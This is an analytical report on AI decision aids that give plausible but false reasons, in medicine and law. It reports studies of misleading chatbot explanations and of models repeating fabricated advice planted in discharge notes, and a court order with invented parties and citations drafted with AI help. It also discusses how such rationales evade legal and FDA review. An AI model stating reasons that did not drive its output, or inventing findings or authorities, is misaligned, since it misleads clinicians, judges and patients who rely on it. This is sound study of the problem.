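In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. They made the first nine answers correct to build trust. Some correct answers came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, "flowers" was the odd one out because the other words were names of flowers, but the chatbot explained that the others were colours. Students did worse on puzzles where correct advice had a misleading explanation than on those where it had a good one, and their confidence did not differ significantly. The two sets of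 puzzles were different, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Every student saw the opening run of correct answers, so the study can't isolate the effect of early success.

AI advice may raise clinicians' confidence more often than it changes their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings, while their confidence changed in 19.2% and usually rose. No group reread the images without AI, so some of that increase may have come from looking twice.

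### Losing the skill to catch errors

A clinician who checks less may also get worse at checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports their results for 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

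The researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have varied with the season. The review identified no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

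| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The higher final figure for the inexperienced group mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure.

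The Norwegian results make a large general loss of skill less likely, but they do not rule out a loss like the one in Poland. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since the Norwegian doctors counted polyps by size rather than by laboratory diagnosis.

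In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report that doctors trained with AI did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, though they studied only six doctors. None of this evidence concerns false reasons, because software that marks a polyp gives no reason for marking it. A rationale could preserve doctors' skill by pointing them to the right features, or weaken it by leading them to accept an argument instead of examining the image.

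Ordinary evaluations would rarely detect either effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance and few measured what happened to patients. About 86% reported favourable results, but a study that ends with the assisted diagnosis can't record an error the same clinician makes alone six months later.

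### Reasons that enter the record

A rationale can also affect people who never used the aid. Suppose an aid correctly diagnoses pneumonia from a shortcut and drafts a note describing a shadow in the lower right lung. The clinician agrees with the diagnosis and signs the note. If the shadow is real, the record describes the lung accurately, though it misstates what the aid relied on. If there is no shadow, the record contains a false finding under the clinician's name, and a radiologist who sees no shadow on the next scan may take that as a sign of recovery.

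A later reader may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the note comes from Hospital B, where the aid's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right (odds of 1.5 to 1). The reader treats the shadow as an independent finding that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, so they multiply the odds by four to get 6 to 1, or a chance of about 86%. If the aid would have described a shadow whether or not the patient had the disease, the chance is still 60%.

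Researchers have tested parts of this chain. The experiments with missing images showed that language models can describe findings in images they never received, so an aid could produce a false note. A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested what happens once false information is in a record. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. One was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk". The models often repeated such advice.

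AI models were fooled by false medical advice more often when it appeared in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). This is worrying because AI-written rationales imitate the language of such notes. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, told HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that a fabricated recommendation "can be repeated as if it were standard care". Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the study used nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts.

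The researchers wrote the false advice themselves, so the study starts after the point where a clinician could have stopped it. Little is known about how often clinicians let a false rationale through. Strong and colleagues found 11 studies of AI in administrative work and documentation, all requiring a person to review and approve the output. In one, specialists who assign billing codes treated the software's suggestions as a "rough draft" and corrected them. Only four of the 11 measured the quality of the output against a correct answer or another rater.

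No study found so far has traced a false rationale from a decision aid through a signed note to a later clinician's error, so that full sequence remains a conjecture. It is also a conjecture that false notes then become training data, but a plausible one, because developers have taken the labels for some X-ray collections from written reports. An aid trained on notes that another aid drafted could learn to reproduce that aid's invented findings, and would score well when tested against them.

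The legal version is even more speculative. In a hypothetical case, a tenant challenges an eviction because the landlord gave notice too late. Software correctly recommends a ruling for the tenant, but drafts an opinion that misstates local law by saying spoken notice is never valid. The judge checks the result and signs. In a system that follows precedent, such a statement from a higher court could bind later judges if the decision rested on it. A trial court's opinion usually would not bind them, but lawyers could still cite it, and research software could retrieve it.

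JudgeGPT, the assistant tested in Pakistan, drew on past court opinions. If courts added AI-drafted rulings to such a collection, the software could cite its own earlier mistakes as authority. The study did not examine whether this happened. In the imagined eviction case, the tenant won and has no reason to appeal, and the landlord would lose an appeal anyway because the notice was late. The false statement about spoken notice could stand until a court relied on it to rule against someone whose notice was valid.

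## What does the law require when a result is right but its stated reason is false?

In the imagined eviction case, the landlord would probably lose an appeal under US rules, because US appeal courts review the judgment, not the opinion explaining it. In *Helvering v. Gowran*, a 1937 tax case, the US Supreme Court said that an appeal court must uphold a correct decision even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". Federal agencies face a stricter rule under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), which lets a court uphold an agency's order only for the reasons the agency gave.

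### Why courts and agencies have different rules

In *Chenery*, managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders, citing earlier court decisions about the duties of people who manage property for others. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway, but the Court would not consider a reason missing from the order and sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result, this time citing its experience and the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld the decision.

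The Court reasoned that sending a case back to a lower court only wastes time if appeal judges can supply the correct legal ground themselves. It treated agencies differently because Congress had given this choice to the SEC, and a court that supplied a new reason would be making the choice itself. *Gowran* has a similar limit, since an appeal court can't uphold a verdict by relying on a fact that a jury must decide but hasn't.

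The stricter rule is still in force. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), an appeals court found that a banking regulator had made legal errors when it banned a bank executive, but upheld the ban because the evidence supported it. The Supreme Court reversed because only the regulator could decide whether to impose the same ban after correcting the errors.

Both rules depend on stated reasons. US federal judges must set out their findings and conclusions when they decide a case without a jury or grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992) that courts must clearly indicate the grounds for their decisions so that the accused can make use of a right of appeal.

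### Which rule suits a decision made with AI?

The *Gowran* rule works well when the outcome depends on a question of law. If a judge adopts an AI draft that cites the wrong statute, and the right statute leads to the same result, the appeal judges can uphold the result and correct the legal error themselves, since the parties would gain nothing from a second hearing.

*Chenery* fits better when the law gives someone a choice, as it does with bail, sentencing or a professional licence. Suppose software recommends eight years in prison for a crime with a range of five to ten, and the judge adopts its reasons, one of which is false. An appeal court may think of good reasons for eight years, but it can't know whether the judge would have chosen eight years for those reasons, and the choice is the judge's to make. Sending the case back also informs the trial court that the software gave a false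 reason, which could prevent later errors if someone looks into it.

Neither rule deals well with a hidden cue, because under both of them the appeal judges start from the reasons in front of them.

| Problem with the stated reason | How someone could find it | Likely result for a correct court judgment | Likely result for an agency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong in law | Read the opinion | Upheld on another ground | Sent back |
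| It relies on an invented fact or authority | Compare it with the record or a law database | Upheld if the rest supports it | Sent back, unless the invention clearly made no difference |
| It is sound but did not drive the result | Test what did drive the result | Upheld | Upheld, unless evidence exposes the real reason |

The closest US precedent for the last row is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before him could have supported the decision. But internal records showed that he had wanted the question well before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his own staff had sought out the request. The Court called the stated reason "contrived" and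 sent the decision back.

A party who suspects a hidden cue would find this precedent hard to use, because courts rarely look behind an official's stated reasons. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, and compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned that way. Courts make an exception only when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A judge who sincerely believes the reasons in an AI draft has shown neither, even if a defendant's postcode produced the recommendation.

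In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher, partly because he had called a radio station, which he had a constitutional right to do. The US Supreme Court held that the board could still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the call. US courts answer that question about people through argument and testimony, but someone with the same version of a decision aid and the same case file could test it by removing a cue, such as the postcode, and running the software again. However, the losing party seldom has the software and may not know which cue to remove.

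### A risk score with a secret method

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a risk score whose method the defendant could not see. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. The developer treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could learn how much weight each factor carried.

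Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed, partly because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be, and it required them to state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge about its limits, including the secrecy of the method.

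Checking the inputs would have revealed a conviction wrongly listed on Loomis's record, but not a factor given an unjustified weight. The requirement for independent reasons is closer to *Gowran*, since the sentence must have enough support without the score. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Nobody could test that statement, and a judge may believe it and be mistaken. In the Dane County bail trial, seeing a risk assessment shifted some decisions towards its recommendation, and the judge could probably have given other respectable reasons for most of those decisions.

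*Loomis* is one of the cases behind a broader argument by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he considers the duty to give reasons part of what makes a court's decision binding, not just a safeguard. In his view, the parties must have a justification for their particular case that a human judge wrote and can defend. He argues that statistical software can't supply one, however accurate it is overall, because its outputs are correlations. A judge who signs a draft without working through it would fail this standard, but a judge whose decision came from a score might still meet it by writing an opinion and being able to defend every sentence.

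### The right to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law comes closer to requiring that the stated reason for a decision be the real one. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the judgment as CK. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score showing that her credit was very good.

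The Austrian court handling the case therefore had strong signs that the information did not describe the assessment that led to CK being refused the contract. It asked the Court of Justice whether she must receive enough information to determine if the decision "was actually based on the information provided", which is almost the definition of faithfulness.

The Court of Justice answered that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain how it had reached the real one. Neither a general account of credit scoring nor plausible reasons that played no part in her score would be enough.

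The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. It suggested that the agency might instead tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose a customer scores 460 and needs 500. The agency could tell her that she would have scored 510 at a different address and 470 with a higher income. She would then know that her address had kept her below 500. If the agency mentioned only her income, its explanation would be true but would hide the cue that mattered.

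CK also needed a way to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving her the formula, the values it assigned to her and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt that recommendation as a minimum. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access. CK is in a better position than Loomis was, because someone independent can at least compare the explanation with the method.

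The judgment has limited reach in hospitals and courtrooms. The right applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", whereas a decision aid by definition leaves the decision to a person. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. The same argument might apply to a clinician or official who nearly always follows an aid, but the court did not decide that. The GDPR also doesn't cover how police, prosecutors and criminal courts deal with offences, which a separate directive governs.

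The EU's AI Act addresses human decisions more directly. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful. It covers a list of high-risk uses that includes helping judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case. The list also includes systems that triage emergency patients, but most diagnostic software is high-risk under a different part of the Act, which Article 86 does not cover.

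Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so delaying the classification rules could in practice delay the right too. Article 86 also has no equivalent of the phrase "actually applied". That requirement would apply only if a court read it into "meaningful", as the Court of Justice did with the GDPR.

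### Invented reasons in a judge's orders

The reasons given in a Mississippi order were more obviously false. In July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the appeal court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist.

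The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited a case that does not exist. He later granted a preliminary injunction against the law. On 22 October 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated that injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

Wingate himself is the source for what is known about AI's role. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "drafting assistant" for the first order. An early draft then went onto the public docket without the usual checks. In the letter, he does not identify which errors came from Perplexity, explain the nonexistent case in the corrected version, or discuss the injunction. The appeal court relied on his account. Arrington (2026),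 in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes the court as blaming the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for misusing the governing law.

Wingate's defence resembled the rule in *Gowran*. He called the mistakes "clerical" and explained in the letter that he meant a failure to check information, not "errors in core legal reasoning" or in the result. The appeal court did not accept that the rest of his analysis was sound. According to Robinson, the majority also found he had misread Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, and one of the three judges joined only the paragraph that vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. So the ruling does not settle whether invented material would be enough to overturn an otherwise correct result.

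Wingate's order shows how much easier invented reasons are to catch. The state's lawyers knew who the parties were and could read the statute. The ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case on the same day. That opinion contained fake quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases, errors that anyone who opened the cited decisions could have found.

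Errors in lawyers' filings have been getting harder to find. In a February 2026 opinion, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. In 2024, the court had decided against adopting a rule it had proposed, which would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. An accuracy check would not have caught a real, correctly quoted precedent that had no effect on the AI's conclusion.

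### What courts let judges do with AI

Courts' own policies mostly cover accuracy and who makes the decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, commits the judiciary of England and Wales to strict safeguards, robust testing and using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". It guides the senior judges and officials who adopt AI tools. Separate guidance makes individual judges personally responsible for what they issue in their name, but does not generally require them to describe the research and preparation behind a judgment. A losing party might therefore never learn that an AI tool had supplied the reasons.

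US practice varies from court to court. The R Street Institute, a US policy group, reports that courts or bar associations in 38 states have rules or guidance on lawyers' use of AI. It also describes a framework from the National Center for State Courts that sorts uses by risk:

| Risk | Example | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Summarising meeting notes | Supervise |
| Moderate | Drafting opinions, legal research | Actively verify accuracy |
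| High | Pretrial risk scores, sentencing recommendations | Review the output and make the final decision |
| Unacceptable | Automated decisions on imprisonment | Not use AI |

The framework treats drafting an opinion as less risky than recommending a sentence. That makes sense if the judge has already decided and the draft only records the decision. But if the judge asks for a draft before deciding, the draft contains a recommendation as well as the arguments for it, so the lower risk rating makes less sense.

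Quebec's courts are stricter, and their 2026 guidelines bar AI from drafting reasons. Such a ban still requires judges to find the arguments themselves, but they could read an AI recommendation first and then write sincere reasons for it.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig has defended judges' use of AI, and his *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026) discusses the rise of AI-written opinions. One good argument for allowing them is that judges have long signed opinions drafted by their clerks. If a judge reads a draft critically and agrees with it, the reasons become the judge's own, whoever wrote them first. But a judge can ask a clerk why the draft relies on one precedent and not another, and the clerk usually knows. A judge who asks a language model the same question will get a fluent answer, but it may be no more faithful than the reasons in the draft.

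Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a less sweeping approach of trying to identify the parts of a court's work where accurate models would not violate due process. Sorting exhibits might be one, since the parties can check the result directly, so nobody needs to know how the software reached it.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

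In medicine, US law attaches a practical benefit to giving reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, but a 2016 statute exempts software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
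2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyzes X-rays or photographs of skin fails the first criterion, so no heat map can exempt it. The fourth criterion matters for risk scores and language models that work from written records.

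FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current, non-binding guidance on the exemption. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from earlier that month. The agency won't treat software for urgent decisions as meeting the fourth criterion, because a clinician would have too little time to review the basis for its recommendations. In the agency's example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as blood pressure and smoking may escape regulation, but the same software would be a device if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

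Whether a plausible but unfaithful rationale meets the fourth criterion depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the medical grounds that justify the recommendation. Suppose software recommends an antibiotic because the patient's ward tends to use it, but displays a guideline that recommends the same drug for the patient's symptoms. A doctor can read the guideline, check whether it fits the patient and decide independently. On this reading, the software meets the criterion even though the guideline did not produce the recommendation.

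"Basis" could also mean what the software actually relied on. In that case the software fails, because the doctor has reviewed the guideline but doesn't know that the software relied on the ward.

Parts of the guidance support the second reading. The FDA wants clinicians to know which inputs the software used to generate a recommendation and to understand how it applied its logic to the patient. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because the clinician can't understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A variable that appears in the rationale but had no effect on the recommendation is not one of those variables.

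The statute and the guidance therefore seem to call for a faithful rationale, or at least one that does not misidentify the main factors. This is an inference, since the FDA does not use the word "faithful" or discuss the problem directly. Its recommendations on the fourth criterion also include no test for distinguishing a faithful rationale from a convincing one.

| What the FDA recommends giving the clinician | Why an unfaithful rationale could slip through |
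|---|---|
| The inputs the software needs | A complete list may be accurate even if one irrelevant input decided the case. |
| How developers built and validated the software | A shortcut can produce good validation results. |
| Relevant information about the patient, and how the logic applied | A false account can use real facts about the patient and look the same as a true one. |

The agency adds that developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Such tests can show whether clinicians understand an explanation, but in the experiments on clinicians' trust, people understood the written explanations well enough and still followed wrong advice.

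The exemption may let software with a persuasive rationale avoid the FDA review that software with no rationale is more likely to face. If the rationale is unfaithful, users of the less regulated product have a false idea of how it works. Software that fails the fourth criterion becomes a device rather than being banned, and the FDA can then ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness. Regulation as a device may be the more honest route to market for a language model whose stated reasons often leave out what influenced its output.

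### Consent and liability

A patient's consent depends on what the doctor discloses. *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 US appeal court decision, requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider important, although many states instead require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Both cases were about the risks of treatment and the alternatives to it, and neither involved software.

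Informed-consent rules apply differently to two kinds of false rationale. If a doctor recommends surgery and repeats an AI-written description of a shadow that isn't on the scan, the patient has agreed based on a false statement about their own body. A court might well consider that statement important to the patient's decision. If the shadow is there but the software responded to a metal marker, the patient has accurate information about their body but a mistaken idea of how strong the evidence is. That mistake is harder to fit into rules about risks, unless relying on the marker made the diagnosis much less certain than the doctor said.

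Negligence law does little about advice that turns out to be right. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused an injury, and a correct diagnosis usually causes none. The claim would come from a later patient, for whom the cue the AI had actually relied on failed. The doctor might then argue that a reasonable colleague would also have believed the AI's convincing explanation. That argument is stronger if the doctor had no way to discover the cue.

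Another question is whether the developer should pay instead of the doctor. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in that answer, but they are right that a developer can rerun its model with a finding removed, while a doctor with a finished recommendation usually can't.

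The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Technical complexity can also justify that presumption when the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. These powers could reveal a hidden cue, but only someone who has suffered damage can invoke them, so a patient who received a correct diagnosis with a false explanation would have no claim.

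## If advice is accurate, do its reasons matter?

A patient who gets the right diagnosis with a false explanation usually has no claim for damages, and on one influential view has lost very little. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge a decision aid by its tested accuracy, whether or not anyone can explain its output. Blackman and Veerapen review 34 papers on the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) and describe London as a figurehead for one side. The papers disagreed, and opinion did not shift toward either side over the six years they covered.

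### The case for judging by results

Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades to steady patients' moods without knowing exactly how it works. Other examples in the reviewed papers include the painkiller acetaminophen, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery. Few patients would refuse an effective treatment because nobody knew how it worked. London therefore sees nothing radically new in relying on a well-tested aid that nobody can explain.

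Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting explanations too much. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes. They believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was wrong, but by then many women had had a more damaging operation than they needed.

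Insisting on an explanation can also mean accepting less accurate advice. If an opaque aid detects 900 of every 1,000 cancers and a readable one detects 870, choosing the readable aid means missing 30 more. This trade-off doesn't always arise, since the readable pneumonia model described earlier was about as accurate as the neural networks. Where it does, Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, doctors would have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with the more accurate AI.

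Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is justified in believing an aid's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from checking the software against known answers, testing whether its results depend on quirks of the model, looking at its history of use and asking experts. They consider an explanation a weaker basis for trust because it often comes from a second program. The doctor would need a reason to trust that program too, and its workings may be just as obscure.

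Durán and Jongsma apply this argument only to believing a result, not to acting on it. Suppose an aid reliably predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction, but each still needs reasons for treating immediately or waiting.

### A trial that measured results

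Breast screening offers a direct test of the argument. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings on the image.

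| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI led to more cancers appearing between screenings. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had decided to tolerate, so AI met the trial's standard. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced these cancers.

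The first row of the table needs some care. It is calculated as

cancers detected at screening ÷ (cancers detected at screening + cancers diagnosed between screenings).

An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later, so the improvement came mainly from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening. Some of these might never have made the women ill. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but long-term death rates would be firmer evidence.

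This is still much better evidence than a test on stored images, because it measures what happened when radiologists used the software. Even if the software had relied on an irrelevant cue, the results would be the same, and a woman whose cancer it helped find would still have benefited.

But the software gave radiologists only a score and some marks, which they could check against the image. It did not write an argument for each diagnosis. The trial therefore supports using accurate advice that comes with few reasons, but it provides no evidence that false reasons are harmless.

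### What an accurate record leaves out

A record of accuracy is an average over past cases. Suppose an aid is right for 98% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and for 68% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so a doctor who knows only that figure will trust it too much for the smaller group. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen says the comparison with lithium fails here. A doctor prescribing lithium knows which facts about the patient she has considered, and can hold back if few people like this patient took part in the trials. When she uses an opaque aid, she does not know which facts affected its advice.

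Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can still compare her patient with the people in the aid's training data if the developer has described them. That works for recorded characteristics such as age, but it would not have worked for the chest drains in the X-ray collections, which nobody had labelled.

Another critic in the review argues that drug trials apply to new settings more reliably than trials of AI. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade. Mammography software faces similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 British screening sites that did not affect patients' care. The new mammograms differed enough from the earlier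 ones that the system's thresholds needed adjusting.

Software also changes after a trial. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Even an apparent improvement like this can change which women get a second reader, because the Swedish trial gave second readers to mammograms with the highest score. The original trial can't show the effect of that change.

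Giving a false reason for accurate advice adds a danger that giving no reason does not, because people apply reasons to new cases. A doctor who knows only that lithium steadies mood has no grounds for expecting the same from other drugs. If a textbook wrongly explained that lithium works by improving sleep, she might give the next patient a sleeping pill instead. The history of radical mastectomy is a good reason to test results, but an even better reason not to act on a convincing explanation that is false.

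These replies do not all count equally against an aid that gives no reasons and one that gives false reasons.

| Reply to the argument from accuracy | Against giving no reasons | Against giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|
| An average can hide patients for whom the aid often fails. | It applies unless the aid's published results cover those patients separately. | It applies, and the false reason may make such a patient look like a safe case. |
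| Patients, equipment and software change after a trial. | It applies only partly, because continued testing can detect a decline without any reasons. | It applies, and staff may watch for the wrong changes. |
| Accurate software may not improve patients' health. | A trial that measures patients' health can answer it. | A trial can answer it only if clinicians in the trial saw the false reasons. |
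| Users apply a stated reason to new cases. | It does not apply, because there is no stated reason. | It applies fully. |

Continued testing therefore answers most of these objections to an accurate aid that gives no rationale, but not to one that gives a false rationale. There is little direct evidence that false rationales cause harm, however, beyond experiments such as the one on architectural styles.

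Some philosophers defend explanations that do not match how the aid works. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, point out that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. The paper cites a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's predictions alone. It also cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

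This is a good defence of approximate explanations. If an explanation helps a doctor predict what the aid will do with the next patient, it must capture something about how the aid works, even if it leaves out much. The defence does not cover text that a language model would write for any diagnosis it was given. Hatherley and colleagues describe a similar problem in a note about a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal because there is no money for it, but is really worried about his own position. The lack of money is real and justifies the decision. But he would still say no if money became available, so his stated reason is a poor guide to what he will do next.

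### Why the argument is weaker in court

Courts often have no equivalent of a biopsy, which can usually settle whether a patient has cancer. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) illustrates this with the case of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army during the Bosnian war. He had supported Bosnian Serb forces that killed and injured Muslim civilians, and an international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting their crimes. In 2013, its appeal judges overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that his support was "specifically directed" towards the crimes. In 2014, appeal judges in another case held that the law did not require this. A software recommendation to convict Perišić would have matched the tribunal's decision in 2011, contradicted the appeal decision in 2013, and been consistent with the law again after the 2014 ruling.

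Researchers measuring accuracy in such cases have to choose a substitute for the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences proposed by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases. It used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. All the models were closer to that average than the judges were.

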